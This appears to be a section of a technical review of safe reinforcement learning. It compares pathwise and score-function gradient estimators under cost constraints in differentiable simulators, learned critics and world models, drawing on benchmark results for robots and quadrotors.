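A differentiable simulator provides the derivatives of its physics, so an agent can use either estimator in the same environment. This makes it a natural place to test whether the choice of estimator matters under a safety constraint. Walter and colleagues compared algorithms with safety filters and found that the ranking depended on the task, but the algorithms differed in more than their estimators. A few studies come closer to isolating the estimator, but each also changes something else.

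### Predicting the cost of the next policy

Most safety benchmarks limit the plain sum of costs over an episode of fixed length. Methods such as CPO nevertheless predict the next policy's cost with formulas for endless, discounted episodes. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, replaced these formulas with a straight-line prediction from the pathwise gradient. For a small change δ in the parameters,

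J_C(θ + δ) ≈ J_C(θ) + δ · ∇J_C(θ)

The error is at most ½K‖δ‖², where K bounds the curvature of J_C. Their algorithm, Constrained Gradient-based Policy Optimization (CGPO), chooses each step by solving

maximise δ · ∇J(θ) subject to J_C(θ) + δ · ∇J_C(θ) ≤ d and ‖δ‖² ≤ R

The second condition keeps the step inside a trust region, where the prediction should be accurate. If every step in the region appears safe, the algorithm takes the one that raises the reward fastest. If every step appears unsafe, it takes the one that lowers the cost fastest. Otherwise it moves along ∇J − ν∇J_C, recalculating the weight ν at each update. If the current policy is safe and the gradients are exact, the next policy can exceed the limit by at most ½KR.

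CGPO also adjusts R. It shrinks the region when the reward changes by much less than predicted, or when the policy is so close to the limit that a prediction error could carry it over. It enlarges the region when the reward changes about as much as predicted and the policy is safely within the limit.

With exact gradients and a trust region that limits each step to 0.02, the vehicle's mean speed rises from 0.8 to 0.82 and then 0.838, before falling to 0.836. The violation rate goes from 2.3% to 3.6%, 5.2% and 5.0%. Without the trust region, the first step would raise the speed to 0.85 and the violation rate to 6.7%, because that rate rises faster than a linear estimate from 0.8 would give.

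CGPO would fail with pathwise gradients of the vehicle's 0/1 cost, because those gradients are always zero. While the policy is under the limit, every step would appear safe. Once it is over the limit, the algorithm would have no direction in which to reduce the cost. CGPO needs a cost with usable gradients, and Dai and colleagues used such a cost in each of their main tests.

### Seven methods on four robots

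They added limits to four tasks in Brax, a differentiable physics engine:

- In CartPole, a cart balances a pole but must keep away from its starting point, where balancing is easiest.
- In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip towards a target without getting too close. (The cost formula in the paper seems to charge for distance instead of closeness.)
- In HalfCheetah and Ant, a robot earns reward for running forward, and its speed is the cost. The limit is half the speed that PPO reached without a constraint.

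Dai and colleagues compared CGPO with six other methods, using five random seeds. PDO is a Lagrangian method with score-function gradients. BPTT-Lag and SHAC-Lag combine a multiplier with pathwise gradients. BPTT-Lag uses backpropagation through time to differentiate through the whole episode, while SHAC-Lag differentiates through short windows. APPO adds a quadratic penalty to steady the multiplier. CPO and CUP have no ordinary multiplier. CPO solves a trust-region problem, and CUP improves the reward first and then moves the policy back within the limit.

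The table gives the millions of simulation steps to convergence, with the violation ratio in brackets:

| Method | Estimator | CartPole | Reacher | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDO | Score-function | 4.99 (12%) | 3.99 (64%) | 3.43 (75%) | 17.0 (52%) |
| APPO | Score-function | 5.95 (7%) | 4.22 (46%) | 3.58 (18%) | 10.8 (10%) |
| CPO | Score-function | 6.72 (6%) | 1.98 (31%) | 5.81 (none given) | 16.9 (25%) |
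| CUP | Score-function | 6.84 (19%) | 7.76 (56%) | 5.12 (57%) | 9.29 (30%) |
| BPTT-Lag | Pathwise | 3.84 (24%) | 2.73 (68%) | 2.32 (62%) | 21.3 (none given) |
| SHAC-Lag | Pathwise | 2.32 (46%) | 2.96 (51%) | 3.15 (66%) | 16.7 (58%) |
| CGPO | Pathwise | 1.77 (4%) | 1.15 (14%) | 2.02 (7%) | 8.52 (6%) |

The violation ratio is the fraction of updates that exceed the limit by more than a small margin, among those that leave the policy near the limit. It does not measure the share of unsafe episodes or the size of the violations. A policy that swings evenly to either side of the limit could score close to 50%. Methods with missing entries never found the best policy within the limit, although the paper still lists step counts for them.

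PDO, BPTT-Lag and SHAC-Lag are the most useful methods to compare because all three use a multiplier. SHAC-Lag needed fewer steps than PDO on every task, though only slightly fewer on Ant, and BPTT-Lag needed fewer than PDO on three tasks. But the pathwise methods did not consistently violate the constraints less. SHAC-Lag had a lower violation ratio than PDO on Reacher and HalfCheetah but a higher one on CartPole and Ant. On CartPole, its ratio was almost four times PDO's.

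How a method handled the constraint mattered more. APPO, which uses a steadier multiplier and score-function gradients, had a lower ratio than both pathwise multiplier methods wherever the paper reports a ratio. CGPO had the lowest ratio on every task and converged fastest.

CGPO's advantage over CPO is harder to interpret. Both solve a trust-region problem, but CPO predicts the cost with a discounted formula that does not match the limit in these tasks. Dai and colleagues measured the errors of both predictions and found that the discounted one was often off by more than the whole change in cost. CGPO's smaller ratio therefore reflects its prediction formula and adaptive step size as well as its estimator. The comparison between PDO and the pathwise multiplier methods has the same mismatch.

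### Why multipliers oscillate

Dai and colleagues report that SHAC-Lag and BPTT-Lag learned quickly but then oscillated around the limit, because the multiplier responds late. The vehicle shows that this can happen with perfect gradients. Let x be the difference between the mean speed and its best value, 0.836, and let y be the difference between λ and its balancing value, 0.97. Close to that point, one update changes them by about

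x: −η_θ (16.5x + 1.03y)

y: +1.03 η_λ x

While the vehicle is too fast, x is positive and λ grows, so λ is highest when the speed returns to the limit. The excess penalty then pushes the speed below the limit, λ starts to fall, and the same overshoot happens in the opposite direction.

The term 16.5x damps the cycle. It arises because the violation rate climbs more steeply as the mean speed rises, so the penalty slows a vehicle that is too fast even before λ changes. Under the two equations, the speed oscillates when η_λ is more than about 64 times η_θ. With the step sizes used earlier, 0.001 for the mean and 1 for the multiplier, a cycle takes about 200 updates, and each cycle is about a fifth the size of the one before.

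If the vehicle had a limit on its average speed instead of its violation rate, the cost would be linear in the mean and the 16.5 would become 0. Without curvature to damp it, the oscillation would never die out. HalfCheetah and Ant resemble this case, since speed is both the cost and most of the reward. This may partly explain why PDO, BPTT-Lag and SHAC-Lag exceeded the limit in more than half of their nearby updates on these tasks, wherever the paper gives a ratio.

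A better gradient estimate removes noise that can restart the oscillation, but it does not make the multiplier respond sooner. To address this delay, *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes an algorithm that estimates the combined effect of all unknown and changing influences on the cost and compensates for it directly.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* identifies another source of instability. As a fixed policy's cost crosses the limit, the minimising multiplier jumps from zero to its largest allowed value, even when the cost estimate has no noise. Adding a quadratic term to the multiplier's objective makes the multiplier vary continuously with the cost.

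The shape of the cost can also keep the multiplier λ from settling. The cost cannot fall below zero, so when the limit is close to zero, λ can only fall slowly. A study of flying robots later found that a cost that grows without bound worsens this imbalance between how fast λ can rise and how fast it can fall.

### Changing only the estimator in CGPO

In an appendix, Dai and colleagues compare the two estimators directly. They first tested how well each one predicts the effect of an update on the cost. An agent moves along a line by up to 0.2 per step, and its cost at position x is

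(x/10)² + 0.1 + 0.1 sin(8x/π)

They divided the error of each prediction by the actual change in cost. A prediction that nothing would change therefore scores 1. These are the average scores in the first of five sets of results, apparently the one with the smallest updates (the paper gives all five the same update size):

| Steps per episode | Score-function error | Pathwise error |
|---|---|---|
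| 1 | 0.34 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.002 |
| 50 | 15 | 0.0007 |
| 100 | 36 | 0.001 |
| 200 | 65 | 0.002 |

From ten steps onward, the score-function prediction was worse than assuming no change. Even in the set with the largest errors, the pathwise score was only about 0.03 to 0.14.

Over a whole episode, the score-function estimator accounts on average for how a new policy changes the states the agent visits. It does this without the slopes of the dynamics, because each action's score multiplies everything that happens later. Dai and colleagues explain that the estimator misses these changes because it does not use the slopes, which is wrong about its average. The errors are much more likely to come from noise. The printed formula multiplies the sum of all the scores by the episode's total outcome, with no baseline, and the cost averages at least 0.1 per step over a full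 ripple. Adding a baseline, or counting only the costs that follow each action, would remove much of that noise.

They then replaced the pathwise gradients in CGPO with score-function ones and trained again with five seeds. This is the closest their paper comes to changing only the estimator in a constrained task. The score-function version learned slowly and unstably, which made it hard to find a good policy within the limit. The paper shows this in training curves but leaves the score-function version out of its table of violation ratios.

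The test probably exaggerates the difference between the two estimators. CGPO's usual gradients come from ten-step windows and use separate critics for reward and cost, whereas the printed score-function formula uses whole episodes and no critic. CGPO also suits precise gradients because its step length is fixed, regardless of the gradient's length, when the whole trust region appears safe or all of it appears unsafe. If the noise in an estimate is ten times as large as the true gradient and points in an unrelated direction, only about a tenth of the step goes the right way and the rest is random.

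### A quadrotor among obstacles

*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to fly a quadrotor drone to a target in a room with four vertical cylinders, with the cylinders' positions available to the policy. The task cost measured how closely and smoothly the drone followed a reference velocity, and obstacle avoidance was a separate constraint.

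The cost at each step depends on the clearance s, the distance from the centre of the drone to the nearest cylinder. Outside a cylinder, the cost is close to exp(−4s), so it is about 1 at the surface and 0.37 at 25 cm away. Inside, it rises with depth but never exceeds 2. This cost has useful slopes on both sides of the boundary, and the upper bound keeps a few bad crashes from dominating the update.

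To focus on the worst moments of a flight, the method combines the costs c_t of its T steps with a smooth maximum:

C = (1/κ) log[(1/T) Σₜ exp(κc_t)], with κ = 20

A similar formula combines the flights in a batch, and a multiplier keeps the result below 0.35, which corresponds to a constant clearance of about 26 cm. The smooth maximum never exceeds the true one, but it can fall short by up to log(T)/κ, or 0.29 for the 300 steps of a training flight. A flight could therefore satisfy the limit even if a single step had a cost of 0.63, a clearance of about 11 cm.

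Tan and colleagues tested each policy on 10,240 flights with an obstacle in the way. They also trained policies with a fixed collision penalty from earlier work, using PPO in one case and backpropagation through the simulator in the other. "Clearance" below is the 5th percentile of the smallest clearance in each flight, and a negative value means that the drone was inside an obstacle:

| Training method | Task cost | Collisions | Clearance | Reached target |
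|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier penalty, PPO | 3.48 | 0.18% | +0.504 m | 90.5% |
| Earlier penalty, backpropagation | 1.70 | 0% | +0.665 m | 100% |
| New cost, λ fixed at 4 | 0.34 | 99.23% | −0.662 m | 100% |
| New cost, λ fixed at 16 | 6.76 | 8.66% | −0.044 m | 67.9% |
| New cost, λ fixed at 32 | 12.05 | 0.29% | +0.081 m | 19.4% |
| New cost, adjustable λ | 1.17 | 0.44% | +0.018 m | 100% |
| CGPO, total cost limit 5 | 6.40 | 4.12% | +0.042 m | 10.3% |
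| CGPO, total cost limit 40 | 0.52 | 92.75% | −0.664 m | 97.7% |

Only the first two rows compare PPO with backpropagation under the same penalty. Backpropagation gave 16 cm more clearance and a lower task cost, and PPO converged to a higher value of each cost during training. This suggests that PPO optimised the same objective less well. If the estimator had instead shifted the policy's trade-off between safety and performance, PPO should have done better on one of the two measures.

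The other rows all use pathwise gradients, yet they differ far more from each other. Raising a fixed λ from 4 to 32 changed the clearance by 74 cm and cut the collision rate from 99% to 0.3%, but the share of flights that reached the target fell from 100% to 19%. At λ = 4, the drone reached every target by flying through the obstacles, which the simulation allowed.

CGPO was just as sensitive to its limit on the total cost. At full speed, a flight straight through the middle of a cylinder has a total cost of about 80. A limit of 40 on the average would therefore allow about half of all flights to do this, if the others stayed well clear. Tan and colleagues also checked how well each measure separates flights with collisions from flights without them, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The total cost scored 0.697 and the smooth maximum 0.998. CGPO's poor result here is weak evidence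 about its gradients, because its constraint was less suitable.

The policy trained with an adjustable multiplier was much safer than the one with λ fixed at 4, even though the multiplier settled at 2.29. The multiplier started at 8, so the drone likely learned to fly around obstacles under the strong early penalty and then needed only a weaker one to keep doing so. Flying through a cylinder and flying around it are probably separate local optima, in which case the history of λ can matter as much as its final value.

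The multiplier λ never settled when the earlier penalty was used instead of the bounded cost. That penalty grows in proportion to depth inside an obstacle and is almost zero outside, so each serious violation raised λ a lot and safe flights hardly lowered it.

The form of the constraint also affected how well the policies performed in new conditions. Tan and colleagues doubled the number of cylinders to eight and reduced the smallest gap between them from 1.4 m to 0.5 m. Over 2,112 flights, the policy with the adjustable multiplier reached the target 99.0% of the time, while the one trained by backpropagation with the earlier penalty reached it 58.3% of the time. At the 5th percentile, the first was 19 cm inside an obstacle and the second was 38 cm inside. Both policies were trained with pathwise gradients, so the estimator cannot account for the difference.

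Even the best policy's smooth maximum averaged 0.571 over the 10,240 test flights, well above its training limit of 0.35, so the results do not show that the method keeps a drone within its limit. The test flights were harder than the training flights, which were not required to have an obstacle between the start and the target.

### Other comparisons in flight and navigation

*Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (Bianco, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer case of the two kinds of training leading to different behaviour. It trained a drone to fly fast through a narrow gap that either stayed still or swung like a pendulum. The objective included a smooth penalty for collisions but no separate limit on them. The policy trained by backpropagation learned the task with all the penalties at full strength from the start. The policy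 trained by PPO on the same objective learned to avoid the gap and never got through.

Unlike the runaway vehicle, which became too fast, this agent became too cautious. The penalties punish every imprecise attempt, and a policy that explores with random actions makes many. PPO succeeded once the researchers raised the penalties gradually, so that the drone learned to cross the gap before learning to do so precisely. Tan's multiplier instead went from high to low. Which order works probably depends on whether the policy at the bad local optimum is reckless or too cautious.

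Even with the gradual penalties, PPO needed 19 times as many simulation steps as backpropagation on moving gaps, averaged over the four of its five runs that converged. But PPO's penalties also had different final weights, such as 70 instead of 27 for collisions. Bianco and colleagues do not attribute the whole difference to the estimator.

A more controlled test used a point that has to pass through a slit in a wall. Both estimators had the same reward, optimiser, learning rate and number of updates. The pathwise agent learned the task with one simulated trajectory per update. The score-function agent, which had a baseline, failed at every batch size tested from 4 to 4,096 trajectories, with a success rate between about 10% and 12%.

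Noise alone does not readily explain this result. Going from 4 trajectories to 4,096 reduces the standard error by a factor of 32, yet success hardly changed. Bianco and colleagues argue that the agent almost never sampled a successful path, so more samples added no signal. But the reward was smooth and penalised distance from the goal everywhere, so unsuccessful paths also carried information. The two agents also optimised different objectives, because the pathwise agent trained without randomness while the score-function agent needed random actions. The test can't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of the estimator.

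Several studies use the same reward for both methods and still leave other differences:

- *E2E-Fly* (2026) reports that backpropagation converged in about 1,200 seconds and PPO in about 4,150, with the same rewards, observations and networks. Backpropagation also reached higher rewards, but its initial learning rate was ten times PPO's.
- In *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe* (2026), SHAC learned to fly and a carefully tuned PPO did not. The paper blames the complexity of the simulated dynamics, and notes that PPO had come close to backpropagation in an earlier study.
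- Deng (2026), in *Backpropagating Through Simulation*, trained a point to reach a goal past two round obstacles. The average return was −14.6 with pathwise gradients and −64.9 with PPO. But being 0.1 units inside an obstacle cost only 0.02 per step, compared with about 1 for being one unit away from the goal, so the return says little about safety.

These differences are partly built into the tools. *DiffAero* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a drone simulator with one reward signal for differentiation, another for ordinary reinforcement learning, and simplified physics intended for the differentiable methods. These features are practical, but a comparison that uses them gives the two kinds of method different problems to solve. Zhang and colleagues add that agents trained by differentiation can easily get trapped in local optima, because the gradients around obstacles act like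 forces that push the drone away.

### The missing controlled test

None of these comparisons had a 0/1 violation cost, which is where theory predicts the sharpest difference between the estimators. HalfCheetah could provide one. Its present limit amounts to an average speed of 2 over an episode. An engineer could instead charge 1 for every step with a speed above 2, and 0 otherwise, and limit the average share of such steps to 5%. Four training runs would then separate the main explanations:

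| Run | Gradient of the reward | Gradient of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | Score-function | Score-function, 0/1 cost |
| B | Score-function | Score-function, sigmoid |
| C | Pathwise | Pathwise, sigmoid |
| D | Pathwise | Score-function, 0/1 cost |

All four runs need the same normal policy with the same fixed noise, the same network and starting parameters, and the same rule for the multiplier. Either all of them should have critics or none should. In B and C, the multiplier should follow the sigmoid's average, so that both runs solve the same smoothed problem. Each run should get equal tuning effort and enough seeds to show how often it ends in a different local optimum.

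Comparing B with C isolates the effect of the estimator, and comparing A with B isolates the effect of smoothing. Comparing A with D shows whether pathwise reward gradients help when the cost still has its jump. Any part of a remaining difference that comes from noise should shrink with larger batches. The engineer should measure the true share of steps above the speed limit on new episodes, with the exploration noise still on, and then repeat the test with the allowed share set to 0.1%, where violations are rare.

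For the one-step vehicle, with small steps and a start below the speed limit, A and D should end at the same speed, and B and C should both end at a lower one. It is still unknown whether a robot with thousands of parameters, stiff contacts and long episodes would show the same pattern.

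## Gradients through learned critics and world models

Most agents have no differentiable simulator. An agent that controls a physical robot, or acts in a physics engine written without derivatives, observes what happened but not how the outcome would change with a slightly different action. It can still use the pathwise estimator if it learns a differentiable approximation of the outcome and computes the gradient from that.

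The usual approximation is a critic Q(s, a), a neural network that predicts the future reward after action *a* in state *s*. If the policy computes its action as a = g(s, ε; θ), the gradient estimate is

∇J ≈ E[∇ₐQ(s, a) · ∇g(s, ε; θ)]

where ∇ₐ is the slope with respect to the action. DDPG and TD3 use this formula with a deterministic policy, so g contains no noise. SAC keeps the noise and adds a bonus for randomness. The agent differentiates only its own two networks, so the environment can be a black box.

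The constrained versions, SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag, train a second critic for the cost and follow the slope of Q − λQ_C. The training target for Q_C(s, a) is

c + γQ_C(s′, a′)

where c is the observed cost, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the current policy would take there. The observed part of this target can come from an old policy, so the agent can store past transitions in a replay buffer and reuse them many times. Methods that do this are called off-policy. PPO is on-policy, which means that it learns only from recent data.

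### How a critic recovers the boundary term

Suppose the vehicle chooses a speed setting *a* deterministically, and wind adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its actual speed. The cost of one trip is still 0 or 1, so its slope is still 0. But the average cost of a setting is the probability that the wind pushes the vehicle over the limit, which rises smoothly with the setting. At a setting of 0.836, this probability is 5% and its slope is 1.03.

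A critic trained to minimise its squared error on many trips approximates this average. Differentiating the critic therefore gives roughly the right gradient. The pathwise estimator failed on the jump because it differentiated each sample before averaging, whereas a critic averages first.

This works less well if the action alone determines whether there is a violation. The average cost is then a step function of speed, which a network can only approximate with a steep curve. The critic acts like the sigmoid substitute or a learned violation classifier, except that training determines the width of the curve.

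A critic also can't learn about violations that are missing from its data. At the 0.1% limit, a typical batch of 100 trips contains no violations, so a critic trained on it would predict zero cost everywhere. Replay helps because the agent can learn from past violations again without causing new ones. A buffer of a million transitions with a violation rate of 0.1% contains about 1,000 violations.

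### An accurate prediction with the wrong slope

Training rewards a critic for predicting the right cost, not for having the right slope. The table compares the true violation rate in the windy example with three imperfect critics, for settings between 0.82 and 0.85:

| Predicted violation rate | Largest error | Slope at 0.836 |
|---|---|---|
| True rate, rising from 3.6% to 6.7% | 0 | 1.03 |
| 5% at every setting | 1.7 points | 0 |
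| Falling steadily from 5.5% to 4.5% | 2.2 points | −0.33 |
| True rate minus 2 points | 2 points | 1.03 |

All three critics are about equally accurate. But the flat one gives a zero gradient again, and with the falling one, a larger multiplier λ would make the vehicle go faster. The last critic has the correct slope, but its values are always too low. This error matters only if the agent uses the critic to decide whether it has met the limit.

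Randomness in the policy reduces slope errors because the estimator averages the slope over a range of actions. For a normal policy and a smooth critic, integration by parts gives

E[Q_C′(a)] = E[Q_C(a) · ε/σ]

The right side is the score-function estimate with the critic's prediction in place of the real cost. The true gradient is E[c(a) · ε/σ], so the error in the critic's gradient is at most its root-mean-square prediction error divided by σ. In the original vehicle problem, with σ = 0.1, a prediction error of 0.02 can change the gradient by at most 0.2. This is tolerable at the 5% limit, where the true gradient is 1.03. At the 0.1% limit the true gradient is only 0.034, so the same critic's error could be six times the true gradient. A critic that always predicts zero has a root-mean-square error of only about 0.03 there, even though its gradient is zero everywhere.

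The bound disappears as σ approaches zero, so it does not apply to the deterministic policies of DDPG and TD3. It also covers only errors on actions that the current policy takes, and a critic can fit the old data in a replay buffer well but still be inaccurate on those actions.

### Two estimators with the same critic

The integration by parts also implies that both estimators have the same average if they use the same smooth critic and fresh actions from the current policy. Any bias from the critic affects them equally, and they differ only in noise.

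PPO and SAC use their critics differently. PPO's critic predicts future reward from the state alone and serves mainly as a baseline, while information about which action was better comes mostly from observed rewards. In SAC, that information comes entirely from the critic. A comparison of PPO with SAC therefore varies the source of this information, the reuse of data and the gradient estimator at once.

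*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* offers a closer comparison with REPPO, an on-policy algorithm that differentiates a critic. In the paper's test-function experiment, described earlier, the accurate approximation was a small network trained on 1,024 points, and the inaccurate one was trained on only 32. Updates were steady with both, so an engineer could not have identified the inaccurate one by looking for noisy updates. The test somewhat favoured the pathwise estimator, because the researchers chose a step size at which the true pathwise gradient worked reliably. Smaller steps made the score-function runs more reliable but took more computation.

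REPPO trains its critic on predictions that combine rewards over many steps, using only data from the latest policy. The critic is accurate only near the actions in that data, so REPPO also limits how far each update can move the policy. It does this by estimating the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the policy being updated and the old policy that collected the data. While the estimate is below 0.1, updates follow the critic's gradient, with a bonus for randomness. Above 0.1, they move the policy back towards the old one.

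Of the removals the researchers tested, only removing this limit made REPPO do worse than PPO. REPPO's average performance also fell steadily as they cut each batch from about 131,000 transitions to 16,000, while PPO did best with small and medium batches. They attribute REPPO's preference for large batches to its critic, which generalises better with more data.

In tests on 23 simulated control tasks and 8 robot manipulation tasks, with 20 random seeds, REPPO achieved roughly 33% higher normalised returns than PPO in about the same training time. About four in five REPPO runs reached 90% of a reference score and never fell below it again, a share some 40 percentage points higher than PPO's.

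A further experiment kept REPPO's critic but replaced the pathwise estimator with the score-function estimator. Another version used PPO's clipped objective, which relies on observed rewards and reweights old actions to account for changes in the policy. The score-function version did much better than the clipped version, which did slightly worse than ordinary PPO. The paper credits the learned values and the absence of reweighting, and recommends the score-function version for policies that the agent can't differentiate. So REPPO's lead over PPO doesn't come only from pathwise gradients. None of these tasks had a safety cost.

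### PPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO-Lag with SAC-Lag on four simulated tasks, with 500 million steps for each method and a cost limit of 25 per episode. In the Ant task, the cost was 1 for every step above a speed limit and 0 otherwise. This kind of jump gives a zero gradient in a differentiable simulator.

SAC-Lag met the limit on all four tasks, so differentiating a critic can work even when the cost is either 0 or 1. Its average cost on Ant was only 0.4. When a humanoid had to move forward under a low ceiling, SAC-Lag earned a reward of 4,988, compared with 2,719 for PPO-Lag, and it was slightly ahead with a robot arm. PPO-Lag earned more on Ant and on a navigation task, where it used most of the allowed cost and SAC-Lag's cost was 5.4.

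Those very low costs probably result from the multiplier, λ. This version of SAC-Lag updates λ using each episode's measured cost, so λ should keep falling while the cost is far below 25. Unconstrained SAC exceeded the limit on all four tasks, so λ was probably still too high at the end of training. The two methods also used different networks and multiplier step sizes, and SAC-Lag capped λ at 2.

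Tuning mattered more than the choice between the two methods. Tomilin and colleagues found that narrowing PPO-Lag's clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised its reward on a block-pushing task from about 25 to 81, while its cost stayed just under the limit.

With less data, critics have a clearer advantage in reward. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) trained agents on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. Training lasted one million steps on the first four tasks in the table and three million on the others. SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag differentiate critics, while CPO and CUP are on-policy and use the score function. The table gives the average cost over 500 test episodes, with the reward in brackets. The cost limit was again 25.

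| Task | SAC-Lag | TD3-Lag | CPO | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 22.1 (1,331) | 20.0 (2,540) | 35.2 (2,369) | 51.5 (2,164) |
| HalfCheetah | 195.3 (3,322) | 9.9 (2,186) | 30.4 (1,802) | 17.8 (1,727) |
| Hopper | 17.1 (932) | 72.9 (1,096) | 61.1 (1,105) | 10.9 (1,386) |
| Walker | 27.1 (921) | 14.1 (2,680) | 44.9 (1,520) | 119.4 (2,136) |
| Humanoid | 0.5 (5,974) | 28.6 (6,085) | 1.7 (5,393) | 13.8 (3,966) |
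| Point robot, goals | 21.3 (20.6) | 24.1 (23.5) | 19.4 (7.1) | 18.5 (9.9) |
| Car, goals | 25.9 (34.8) | 27.3 (29.9) | 29.6 (12.1) | 11.9 (17.2) |
| Point robot, buttons | 26.9 (32.6) | 16.5 (34.7) | 31.1 (12.0) | 24.4 (6.9) |

On the three navigation tasks at the bottom, the methods with critics earned at least about twice as much. Safety did not follow this pattern. SAC-Lag exceeded the limit on four tasks, TD3-Lag on three, CPO on six and CUP on two. Liu and colleagues note that CPO and CUP were still improving on several tasks and may have needed more steps.

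SAC-Lag's average cost of 195.3 on HalfCheetah, with a standard deviation of 389.3, may come from a single failed run. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, so if one of the five runs broke the speed limit at almost every step and the other four never did, the average and standard deviation would be close to these values. If that is what happened, the failed run resembles the runaway vehicle, whose penalty had no effect.

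Tomilin and colleagues report a run of the standard OmniSafe implementation of PPO-Lag on the same Ant task. After two million steps, its reward was close to 3,000 and its cost oscillated around 25. The reward is more than twice SAC-Lag's in the table, but the run used twice as many steps and a different set-up.

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes SAC-Lag as needing less data but having biased value estimates, and PPO-Lag as having more stable updates. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), however, the paper's own off-policy method was more stable than PPO-Lag and CPO, with its cost varying less around the limit, and it also needed fewer steps. That method also uses several reward critics and a modified optimiser, so its stability can't be attributed to the pathwise estimator.

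None of these comparisons changed only the estimator while keeping the critics and data fixed. Adding a cost critic to REPPO and repeating its estimator swap would provide such a comparison for a constrained task.

### Cost estimates that are too low

A critic's errors can do harm even when they average zero, because the policy looks for actions with a low predicted cost. Suppose ten actions all have a true cost of 5%, and the critic's errors are independent and normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of one percentage point. The lowest of the ten predictions averages about 3.5%. A policy that picks this action is no safer than before, but the critic underestimates its cost. That prediction then enters the training target for earlier states, so the error can spread and grow.

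*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compared the critic's cost prediction in SAC-Lag with the average discounted cost over 100 episodes of the current policy. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policies often exceeded the limit.

They argue that a constrained agent needs a more accurate cost critic than reward critic. A reward critic can be useful even if every prediction is too high, as long as it ranks actions correctly. But the agent compares predicted cost with a fixed limit, so a constant error in the cost critic matters. In their algorithm, the multiplier λ is updated from the cost critic's predictions, so a low estimate also reduces the penalty. For example, if the vehicle's critic is always two percentage points too low, λ settles when the critic predicts the 5% limit, although the true violation rate is 7%. Updating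 λ from measured violations would correct this error, but not an error in the critic's slope.

Their remedy, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), trains several cost critics that start from different random weights. It uses

mean prediction + k × standard deviation of the predictions

as the cost estimate, usually with k = 0.5. If four critics predict 3%, 4%, 5% and 6%, their mean is 4.5% and the cautious estimate is about 5.1%. The policy also differentiates this estimate, so it moves away from actions on which the critics disagree.

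CAL replaces λ in the policy update with

max(0, λ + κ(Q̂_C − d))

where Q̂_C is the average cautious estimate and κ is a fixed weight. The penalty therefore rises as soon as the estimated cost exceeds the limit, before λ itself has had time to grow. It also weakens at once when the estimate is below the limit.

With k = 0, CAL had many more violations and never settled within the limit on two navigation tasks. Setting k too high reduced the reward. With κ = 0, performance oscillated strongly. All these tests used the pathwise estimator, so the improvement came from better cost estimates and a faster penalty.

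Wu and colleagues also varied how much each method reused its data. CAL usually made 20 updates per environment step, more than the other off-policy methods did by default. Giving those methods 20 updates per step as well raised their rewards but did not help them stay within the limit.

An ensemble of critics can fail when costs are rare. In one of the navigation tasks, where few steps had a cost, even the cautious estimate did not overestimate costs early in training. If none of the critics has been trained on many violations, their predictions can all be similarly low.

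Underestimation has causes other than replay. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) attributes violations to it in methods with and without a multiplier, and adds a cost near situations that the agent remembers as costly. According to *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), the original version of this remedy was for on-policy methods.

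Liu and colleagues correct the critic's predictions by subtracting the difference between their average and the average cost of recent episodes. They call this a heuristic because the two averages cover different states. Their method also relies less on the critic's local slope. During training, it samples small random changes to an action, usually 15 or 63 of them, and checks whether any has a predicted cost closer to the limit. If so, the update pulls the policy towards the best of these actions, in addition to following the usual gradient. Because this compares predictions a finite distance apart, it could find a safer action even where the critic is locally flat.

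When added to SAC-Lag, the method kept the average cost between 0 and 14.4 on all eight tasks. It more than doubled the reward on Ant but lowered it on HalfCheetah and two of the navigation tasks. However, the method depends on the accuracy of the critic's predictions, so if the critic fails to predict a hazard, the method will not find a safer action near it.

### Learned world models

An agent can also learn a world model, a network that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, the reward and the cost. The agent can use it to generate imagined trajectories and apply the chain rule through them, as it would in a differentiable simulator. One version of CGPO does this. The agent can learn from imagined collisions without causing real ones, but errors in the model can mislead it.

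*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As et al., 2022) introduced LAMBDA, which learns from camera images. According to the paper, it uses pathwise gradients for both reward and cost. The real cost may be 1 for hitting an obstacle and 0 otherwise, but the model's predicted cost is differentiable. Critics estimate the reward and cost beyond the end of each imagined trajectory.

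A policy trained in a single learned model can exploit the model's mistakes, for instance by driving through an obstacle that the model has not learned. LAMBDA therefore samples several plausible models, runs the policy in each, and uses the highest predicted cost for the constraint. It also uses the highest predicted reward, to encourage exploration. LAMBDA met the cost limit on all six standard Safety Gym tasks and needed less data than the methods it was compared with. As and colleagues credit both the model and its treatment of uncertainty for these results. The results therefore show that pathwise gradients can work with learned costs, but they don't show that pathwise gradients work better than score-function gradients in the same model.

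The estimator in *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) is harder to identify. The paper describes several versions of its method, built on the world-model algorithm Dreamer. One trains a policy on imagined 15-step trajectories, using what the paper calls stochastic backpropagation, another name for the pathwise estimator. But the printed formula blocks the gradient through the predicted reward and cost, and it lacks the log-probability that a score-function estimator would need. Taken literally, the formula would train the policy only to be random, so it is probably incomplete.

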